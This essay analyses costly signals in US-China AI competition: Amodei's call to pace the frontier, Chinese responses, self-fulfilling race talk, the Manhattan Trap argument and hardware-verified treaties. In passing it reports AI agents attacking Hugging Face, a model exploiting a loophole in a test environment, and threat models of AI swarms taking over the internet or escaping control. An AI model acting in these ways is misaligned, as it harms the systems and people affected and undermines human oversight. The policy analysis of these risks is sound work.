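A costly signal of a belief is an action that someone without the belief would not think worth taking. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can't see how able applicants are but can see how long they studied. Suppose able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and a unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1. If employers pay 2 to people with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else, able workers will study, because the raise of 1 exceeds their cost of 0.75. The others won't, because the same education would cost them 1.5. Employers can then identify able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing. If employers required only half a unit, everyone would study, and education would no longer distinguish able workers from others.

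James Fearon applied this idea to diplomacy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

A government's or company's action is evidence that it believes in AGI only if it would have been less likely to act that way had it expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did.

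A state that doubts AI will take off might well build data centres, because it could rent out the computing power even if no takeoff came. A giant cluster with no use except training ever larger models would cost a doubter more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one or two years, and infers from China's calm about this gap that its leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement. But a state that can't get enough chips may look calm whatever it believes, because it has no quick remedy.

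Secrecy costs a doubter more, because a company that keeps its best model off the market gives up sales. But secrecy is an awkward signal, since people keep secrets to avoid notice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project because they had stopped publishing papers on fission, though they hadn't meant to reveal it. Companies also keep secrets for ordinary reasons, such as stopping competitors from copying a product.

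A company that pauses its own models loses revenue immediately, and loses more if the pause is long and its rivals carry on. Short pauses after an accident, like OpenAI's, are weaker evidence of what the company believes.

A company that publishes evidence that its own AI behaves dangerously damages its reputation and invites regulation. This signal has an advantage over the others because a rival can run the same tests on its own models. Some Chinese models already give cause for concern. According to Mint, the American firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a closed test environment, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng warned that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". A Chinese official is likely to trust such findings more than an American's warning. But the findings bear on whether people can control AI, and hardly at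 all on how fast it will take off.

Policies with little downside are poor signals of what a state believes about AGI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures that have little downside or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proves unlikely. This is a sensible way to choose policies under uncertainty. But if Washington adopted all 23, Beijing would learn almost nothing about what Washington expects, because a government that doubted automated AI research was coming could adopt them too.

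### Why export controls fit ordinary rivalry

Controls on chip exports look more informative because they cost chipmakers sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20 per cent to around 5 per cent, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). But the officials who impose the controls bear little of that cost, most of which falls on Nvidia. These officials also have reasons for the controls that are unrelated to a takeoff.

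Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, gives both kinds of reason. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he objects to American hardware powering Chinese data centres, whether it helps them reach the frontier or compete with American companies around the world. He also expects Chinese cloud companies to supply AI to the country's security services. Even a government that thought of AI as ordinary software would want to prevent the commercial competition and the supply of AI to the security services.

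Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He added that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. This rule loses Anthropic paying customers, so it is a costly signal, but mainly of the company's distrust of the Chinese state. Anthropic could distrust Beijing just as much if it expected AI to advance slowly.

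Suppose a government would restrict chips 90 per cent of the time if it expected a takeoff, and 70 per cent of the time if it only wanted to stay ahead economically. An analyst who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Washington expects a takeoff should raise that estimate to only about 36 per cent after seeing it restrict chips. The H200 licences might lower the estimate again.

Chinese observers use chip controls to judge American intentions. Fudan University's commentary calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in talks about AI. It interprets American policy as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and keeping China behind, and quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's remark that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. An American who believes in AGI sees chip controls and warnings about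 superintelligence as parts of one policy, while Beijing sees the controls as a reason to distrust the warnings.

### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow how fast they improve AI (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

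Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones if they could verify it. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, without halting training.

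*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also asked Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machinery to China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries. Amodei predicted that these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. The Chinese state-run tabloid Global Times quoted this prediction in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further.

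The economics writer Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that the call for a slowdown is a costly signal. A coordinated slowdown would let upstart competitors catch up, he says, so companies that ask for one against their financial interests must be sincere. This is too generous, because asking for a slowdown costs much less than slowing down, and a coordinated one could protect the leaders if it also bound the upstarts. Amodei says that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

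Anthropic's decision to let in evaluators is better evidence of sincerity. It committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and doing so exposes its secrets. It also ties its hands in Fearon's sense, because the evaluators could report a broken promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they had started work by November, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But a company preparing to sell shares might accept inspection for the sake of its reputation. And Beijing has little reason to rely on METR, an American organisation, when Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

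Amodei also does not speak for the American government. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that two days after the essay appeared, Trump dismissed calls for him to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that America's best-known believer in AGI had not convinced his own president.

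### How China answered

The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. The wording is hostile, but the accusation is close to what he proposed.

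Chinese critics also questioned his motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. If governments think AI will decide the future of civilisation, he said, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation rises. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The theory of cheap talk predicts that listeners will look for what a speaker stands to gain, as these critics did.

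One comparison suggests that the requests provoked the hostility more than the warning did. On 10 September, before Amodei's essay, a Chinese news site carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who had warned that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The excerpt that Cowhig translated relays this warning without attacking it or the researchers. They had asked nothing of China, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, had quit Anthropic over his concerns. This is only one comparison, though, and newspapers are usually more neutral in news reports than in editorials.

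Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, describing the difficulty from Beijing's side, told KPBS that if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, it's unclear what the cooperation would consist of. Amodei's position is coherent for someone who believes in AGI and fears both losing control of AI and losing to China. But a company that wanted to weaken its cheaper Chinese competitors could have made the same requests.

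Chinese industry gave a different kind of answer. At Huawei's annual conference, the company's Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers Americans described. He suggested that because American companies have so much computing power, perhaps only they know how far their models have got. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* reports that he called for a balance between development and risk. He treated the Americans' fear as private information that China could obtain only by building stronger models, not as a lie. He also had a commercial reason to recommend speeding up, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment needed to do so.

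The official replies also revealed little about what Beijing believed. It wants the chip controls lifted, so it would have good reason to call the essay fearmongering even if it had privately found the evidence alarming. The security minister's essay, published the day after Amodei's, does not mention extinction, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out. But the safety framework that Chinese regulators issued in the same week warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that might exceed human control, according to Mint. Officials had probably drafted most of it before Amodei wrote his essay, so it's better evidence of what they think than of whether he persuaded them. They were already closer to his view on self-acceleration than the foreign ministry's reply suggested.

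### The danger of half-persuasion

Noahpinion considers it reasonable to fear that China would overtake America if America slowed down, and asks how to get China to slow down too. One obvious way is to frighten China's leaders, but the result depends on what they come to fear.

Suppose the Americans persuade a doubter to raise its probability of a fast takeoff from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. In the illustrative model, the doubter at 2 per cent doesn't respond to a racing rival, because racing too would win back 1.4 in chances of coming first but lose it 2. At 10 per cent, racing would win back 2.9, so it races. The believer, at 52 per cent, was about 0.9 better off racing alone than if nobody had raced, but it is 10 worse off once the doubter races too.

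The table shows how the doubter's choice changes with its beliefs about speed and danger. The loss is relative to a world in which nobody races.

| What the doubter believes | If the believer races, the doubter | Doubter's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a fast takeoff, shared danger of 8 | stays out | 9.4 |
| 10% chance, danger of 8 | races too | 10.0 |
| 10% chance, danger of 8 plus 2 more if it races too | stays out | 10.9 |
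| 2% chance, danger of 25 | stays out | 26.4 |
| 10% chance, danger of 25 | races too | 27.0 |

In this illustration, persuading the doubter that takeoff will be fast and decisive makes it race but barely increases what it would give up for a deal. Persuading it that the danger is greater nearly triples what it would give up and does not make it race. A state that wants joint restraint should therefore warn about loss of control or misuse, and leave out how much the winner will gain. It should also stress that a second racer adds to the danger, because even a doubter at 10 per cent stays out of the race if it believes this.

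Smith's own argument for taking AI seriously is mostly of this kind. He imagines an angry teenager who uses AI to design a deadly virus and orders it from an unscrupulous laboratory. That could happen without any takeoff or decisive advantage, and it would threaten Chinese cities as much as American ones. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligent AI could design such a virus. Smith urges readers not to listen to them, but Chinese leaders would probably ask their own biologists.

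A warning about danger can also backfire by provoking an attack. In the illustration, when the shared danger was 25, sabotage that removed the danger was worthwhile at any probability of a fast takeoff. A rival that fears the danger enough to want a deal may therefore attack if it can't get one. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed that American companies were close to AGI, and he thinks an overwhelming lead could make China believe it was running out of time to act.

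Half-persuading a rival need not cause a race. The doubter at 10 per cent would prefer that nobody raced, and would start racing only if it were about 89 per cent sure that its rival was going to. If the believer held back and the doubter could see this, both would stay out. Half-persuading a rival is dangerous when the persuader keeps racing, and an American slowdown no longer than the American lead, combined with controls meant to widen that lead, would look much like racing to Beijing. In his November essay Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

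## Calls for a Manhattan Project and self-fulfilling race talk

Americans who talk about an AI race with China could bring one about, even if they were wrong at first to think China was racing. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and it fails because they all withdraw their money.

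A self-fulfilling belief is false at first and becomes true because of what the people who hold it do. If China was always going to race towards AGI, the Americans who warned of it forecast correctly. If China started racing for a reason unrelated to their warnings, such as the success of ChatGPT, the warnings came true by coincidence.

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how threats work between states. In the spiral model, a state arms itself out of fear, its rival takes the weapons as a sign of aggression and arms too, and each response seems to confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, the rival is already aggressive and sees restraint as weakness, which invites it to go further. The models imply opposite policies, and which one applies depends on what the rival wants. If China's leaders doubt a fast takeoff, the spiral is the main worry, because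 any crash programme of theirs would be a reaction to American actions. If they secretly expect one, American restraint could let them take the lead.

### What each call claimed and what it paid for

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China and wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. He argued that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI, then try to outbuild the Americans and steal their algorithms. Because this was a forecast, his case for racing allowed that China still had doubts about AGI. No government paid for his plan. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and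 data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the top recommendation of its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give the industry's orders the highest priority in the supply chain. The commission did not propose a funding amount.

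Its evidence about China concerned AI in general. It described China's target of raising national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and a network of data centres in western China that had received about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28.4 billion from other investors. It counted about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models. It also reported weaknesses. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind, programmers complained of bugs in Huawei's software, and the chief executive of Baidu, a Chinese search company, said that having too many models wasted computing power. Censors also required companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 prepared questions.

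None of this shows that China was racing to AGI. The nearly 800-page annual report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He may have had secret information, but a commission trying to persuade Congress had strong reason to print any public evidence it could find. A year later Congress had not created the programme.

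The warnings gained better evidence on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could nearly match American ones, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government wanted. DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund's founder, and Beijing had given it little attention.

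People took R1 as support for the policies they already favoured. Amodei argued that it made chip controls more important, opponents of the controls argued that they had failed, and others used it to call for less regulation. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the day after R1's release, before the panic, and had clearly planned it for longer, so it was not an American response to R1. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), they promised $100 billion to $500 billion, while the original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Even the lower figure is more than three times the cost of the wartime project, and private investors could promise it without an act of Congress.

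On 24 November 2025 Trump launched a programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. His order on the Genesis Mission directed the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data and use AI agents to speed up research. He described a race for global technological dominance in the order, but he did not set a goal of reaching AGI, and the work depended on funding from Congress. A government with the diffusion view could have issued the same order, and China's AI+ plan, published three months earlier, also promoted AI in scientific research.

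Private companies are spending enormous sums, while the US government has borrowed the Manhattan Project's name for a science programme. A Chinese analyst who followed only the names of these proposals would think the United States was moving steadily towards a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### Who used the China story

Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote the Transformer article, drew on a forthcoming paper she wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace American fears of losing an AI race back to China's 2017 plan, and find that companies soon learned to use those fears. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defence contractors used the same fear to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from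 about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In those years Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, won one worth $249 million.

One doubtful claim came from Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Graylin estimates that total American spending is more than ten times China's, so Wang's figure could be right only for something narrower, such as government spending. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI war".

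Other accounts support the finding that the argument works. Andreessen said that officials who favoured regulating AI changed their tone when he brought up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", according to Lawfare. By 2026 the argument had spread to local disputes over data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down.

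This is good evidence that companies gained from the story but weaker evidence that they caused the policies. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was asking technology companies to help the military with AI, and a Pentagon worried about China would probably have spent more on AI without the companies' encouragement. People have also used the story for opposite purposes. Biden officials used it to justify chip controls, which cost Nvidia sales, and companies under Trump used it to argue for fewer rules. Liu acknowledges that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it, and the story could be true even if they profit from it.

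Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the organisations that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking about AGI. Many of the people who took AGI seriously early on worried about losing control of it. They helped bring the ideas of short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage to Washington, where others linked them to rivalry with China.

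*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the argument, that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. According to the quoted passage, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. This describes the two governments in 2024 well, but it underestimates Chinese companies, since DeepSeek's founder puts AGI ahead of revenue. Hawks make the reverse mistake. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* attributes Chinese progress to companies acting at the party's behest, but a laboratory's success in closing a gap does not show that the party directed the work or wants superintelligence.

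### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* to answer people like Aschenbrenner. They accept the beliefs that motivate racing and argue that the same beliefs make racing a terrible idea. They don't try to settle whether superintelligence is near or how likely people are to lose control of it.

Their argument takes two premises from the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that states understand this advantage and act rationally to survive. A state that did not understand it would have no reason to race.

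Katzke and Futerman draw three dangers from these premises.

- **War.** A rival that expects the winner to disarm it has the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on. Secrecy helps little. If the rival's spies can get in, the rival steals the research and keeps pace, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to overpower the world's armies would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else if it escaped, and the rapid growth it needs would leave little time to make it safe.
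- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controls such an AI could overpower Congress, the courts and the police as easily as a foreign army. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

The arguments for the three dangers differ in strength. The first depends entirely on what the rival believes. The second is weaker if power builds up slowly. The third requires only a decisive advantage and an AI that obeys a small group. It may be the hardest to answer, because better engineering would not remove the danger. The builders could design the AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone would work out how to do this properly in a secret crash programme.

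They conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game in RAND's model. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so cooperation would be easy even between states that hardly trust each other.

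The result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or tyranny. Someone who takes those dangers less seriously will choose a higher number, so the table reflects Katzke and Futerman's conclusion more than it supports it.

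In another of their examples, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it regards as equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. If American officials lowered their estimate of China's chance from 20 per cent to 5, they would stop by the same reasoning. A lobbyist who exaggerates China's ambitions can therefore change the decision without altering anyone's view of the technology.

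### When the rival does not believe in the prize

If the rival doubts that AI will take off quickly, the premise about awareness fails, and most of the danger of war disappears. Katzke and Futerman dismiss this case quickly. They argue that if America's rivals have not "woken up", the United States has no reason to race, because the point of racing was to beat them.

This reply answers someone whose only motive is fear of being second today. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expected China to join the race later and wanted as long a lead as possible before it did. It also assumes, as Katzke and Futerman state openly, that states want only security. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would see a rival's inaction as a strong reason to hurry. They quote Amodei's hope, in a 2024 essay, that democracies could use AI to turn a temporary advantage into an "eternal 1991", the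 year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese reader might doubt that such a plan is only defensive.

A doubting rival also weakens another of Katzke and Futerman's arguments. Critics say that a leader could gain a decisive advantage slowly, by pulling further ahead each year. Katzke and Futerman reply that the losing side would see this coming and intervene, and that gradual gains would spread across borders anyway. But a doubter would not see it coming, because it might regard the growing gap as ordinary industrial competition for years, so only the point about gains spreading still applies.

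The other two dangers remain whatever the rival believes. Losing control of an AI would be just as bad for a lone racer, and its leaders could still turn the AI on their own citizens. But a lone racer can at least slow down, because nobody is close behind. A believer in fast takeoff whose rival doubts it should therefore be willing to use part of its lead for safety, and it has the most to lose by persuading the rival that a race is on.

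*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure a rival that might otherwise start a preventive war. It argues that such restraint would benefit the United States itself, because a war with a country of similar strength would do it so much damage. Reassurance is difficult partly because companies, not the government, build most American AI. Chinese observers have treated private American companies' abilities as an extension of the state's, and the Pentagon added to the difficulty in 2025 by giving four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a president renounced a Manhattan Project while these companies kept building, that might not reassure anyone in Beijing.

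### Whether American talk changed Chinese policy

Race talk would count as a self-fulfilling prophecy if China was not racing to AGI before it, started afterwards, and would not have started without it. The first condition largely holds for the Chinese government, but there is little sign so far of the second. In April 2026, almost two years after *Situational Awareness*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but policymakers are more focused on several other AI races, including one for more efficient models. The AI+ plan, the most important Chinese policy to follow the American calls, was about adopting AI.

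China's other steps have plausible causes that have nothing to do with speeches about a race to AGI.

| Chinese step | What came before it | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | AlphaGo's victories | China's own planning |
| State Council urges faster self-reliance, March 2023 | American chip controls of October 2022 | Chip controls, added to older plans |
| Politburo mentions AGI, April 2023 | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | ChatGPT |
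| AI+ plan, August 2025 | Manhattan Project proposal, DeepSeek's success, *Winning the Race* | China's existing policy of diffusion |
| Pressure on companies to match Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic's release of Mythos | A new foreign capability |

China wanted a leading AI industry before Americans began to talk about a race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission traces China's wish to escape dependence on foreign technology back to Mao. In 2015 China aimed to make 40 per cent of its own mobile-phone chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi telling a Politburo study session in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". At least some of what hawks report as proof of a race would therefore have happened without one.

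American controls had a clearer effect than American rhetoric about a race. The United States cut Huawei off from Google's version of the Android operating system in 2019. Five years later, Huawei's replacement, which Western critics had dismissed, ran on more than 900 million devices. Huawei also built its own software for training AI, partly in case Washington blocked the American tools. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), chip controls made Chinese AI development more expensive and uncertain, and companies adapted with more efficient models and chips that met the export rules. DeepSeek's founder complained that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money, IT Brief UK reports.

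The controls are only partly a rival explanation, because beliefs about AGI helped produce them. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chips partly because officials feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The controls then strengthened China's drive for its own chips, which American hawks can cite as evidence of a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the escalation of controls and Chinese responses a "snowball effect", and warns that a cornered China would look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. This escalation follows the spiral model, but so far it has produced a contest over chips and supply chains, and China could want its own chips just as much if it expected AI to spread over thirty years.

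An older case shows that an American programme can set off a Chinese one. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping, to urge a response, and China set up the 863 Program for advanced research that year. The programme went on for decades, although the United States never built the shield. China spread the money over biotechnology, computing, energy and other fields rather than copying the American goal, much as it later did with AI.

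Talk of an AI race has had more effect in Washington than in Beijing. American officials came to see AI mainly as a contest, and according to Transformer, Biden's senior staff told Axios that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. The deterrence model would justify this approach if Beijing had been secretly racing to superintelligence. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says some people on both sides see it as a race, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports are some evidence against a secret one.

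The illustrative race model suggests why talk alone may not have been enough. The doubter at 13.5 per cent starts racing only if it is about 80 per cent sure that its rival will race. If it began 60 per cent sure, it would need evidence nearly three times as likely to come from a country that was going to race as from one that was not. An unfunded recommendation from a commission is much weaker evidence, since Congress receives many such recommendations and ignores most of them. A real Manhattan Project, with a budget and guarded sites, would be far stronger evidence than the doubter needed.

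## Agreements between powers that expect different futures

Governments with different AI forecasts value the same promise differently. A government that expects no superintelligence for decades gives up little, by its own estimate, when it promises not to build one, and a government that expects it soon would concede a lot for that promise. The disagreement can make a race or an attack more likely, but it can also give the two sides something to trade.

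### Selling a promise that seems cheap

Suppose a doubter promises not to let AI take over its AI research. If a fast takeoff is possible, keeping the promise will make the doubter lose 100 and its rival gain 100. If not, the promise changes nothing. The doubter puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 13.5 per cent, so it expects to lose 13.5. The believer puts the chance at 52 per cent, so it expects to gain 52. If the believer gives the doubter something worth 30 to both in return, both expect to come out ahead. If both had put the chance at 52 per cent, the doubter's expected loss would equal its rival's expected gain, and no such trade could benefit both.

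The compensation should be something both sides value similarly, however fast they expect AI to advance. Chips are a poor choice because the side that expects a fast takeoff thinks chips could decide the race. Tariff cuts or farm purchases would work better.

By the same calculation, the believer would lose 52 by promising to stop, and the doubter would value that promise at only 13.5, so the doubter would not pay enough to secure it. The difference in beliefs therefore favours a one-sided deal in which the believer pays the doubter to stop and carries on itself. If both promise to stop, each gives up as much as it gains by its own estimate, and the difference in beliefs has no effect.

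Shared danger can still make mutual restraint worthwhile. In the extended RAND model, the believer gains only about 0.9 by racing alone, while a doubter that puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 2 per cent loses 9.4, mostly because it shares the danger. The doubter could give the believer 1 in return for restraint and still be much better off. If the doubter thought there was no danger, it would give at most 1.4. A believer that put the chance of a fast takeoff above about 55 per cent would ask for more than that.

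### Promises that wait for a sign

The two sides can also agree on measures that take effect only if something happens that one of them doesn't expect. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty that would restrict AI development only when models came too close to being able to cause global threats.

Suppose a halt to the largest training runs would cost each country 20 units of growth, and the halt begins only if an agreed sign of AI self-improvement appears. A country that doubts a fast takeoff and puts the chance of that sign at 10% expects to lose 2 units by signing. A country that expects a fast takeoff and puts the chance at 60% expects to lose 12, but the treaty would restrain its rival in the cases it worries about most. The doubting country is in effect selling insurance against an event it thinks very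 unlikely, and neither country has to admit that it is wrong before signing.

This works only if the sign would be unlikely to appear without a takeoff. A power that doubts a takeoff would be foolish to accept "AI writes most of a laboratory's code" as the trigger, because Anthropic and MiniMax both say they have passed that point.

### Why the doubter may refuse or defect

If the believer offers 40 for a promise that the doubter thought would cost 13.5, the doubter can infer that the believer puts the chance of a fast takeoff above 40 per cent, and may wonder what the believer has seen in its laboratories. The doubter will then raise its price, perhaps beyond what the believer will pay. As in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, the other player's willingness to deal is evidence. The sale still goes through if the doubter attributes the believer's confidence to science fiction or salesmanship rather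 than secret knowledge.

The doubter may also suspect that the believer just wants to slow a competitor. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit in Washington, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The difference in beliefs makes a lopsided deal more likely, and such a deal would seem to prove them right.

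A doubter that changes its mind may no longer want to keep its promise. If its probability rises from 13.5 to 80 per cent, it expects to lose 80 by keeping the promise, and it has already spent the 30 it received. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and a contingent promise makes it worse, because the evidence that triggers the promise may also convince the doubter that it would lose too much by keeping it. The best safeguard is probably for the same sign to trigger both sides' obligations. A doubter that had become convinced would also fear its rival more, and might prefer to stay in the treaty as long as it could see that the rival had stopped.

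The two sides may never agree on what should trigger a treaty. Suppose it took effect when AI doubled a laboratory's rate of progress. METR estimated that AI had about doubled Anthropic's, but the estimate was so uncertain that honest inspectors could disagree about whether the treaty was already in force. A trigger that everyone could see, such as a sudden jump in economic growth, would satisfy the side that doubts a fast takeoff but might come too late for the side that expects one.

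### Trusting the chip instead of the rival

If a state can check what its rival's computers are doing, it has less need to know why the rival signed an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to advanced AI chips. The processor would sit in a secure enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it, and could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A government could use it to show, for example, that a data centre was following agreed safety rules.

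Each side would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the processor. The two could design it together and make each other justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could design and build its own processor to the same specification, and every device would carry both and lock if their outputs differed. One side's enclosure could also sit inside the other's. Each side would then rely on its own component instead of its rival's honesty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the cost of the security measures, say from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, would be tolerable.

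Inspectors from both sides would also watch the factories and closely examine a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices slipped into production. By the same formula, the chance would be about 10 per cent with 100 doctored devices and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. Sampling therefore protects well against a state secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, but poorly against someone extracting a finished model, which may take only one compromised device.

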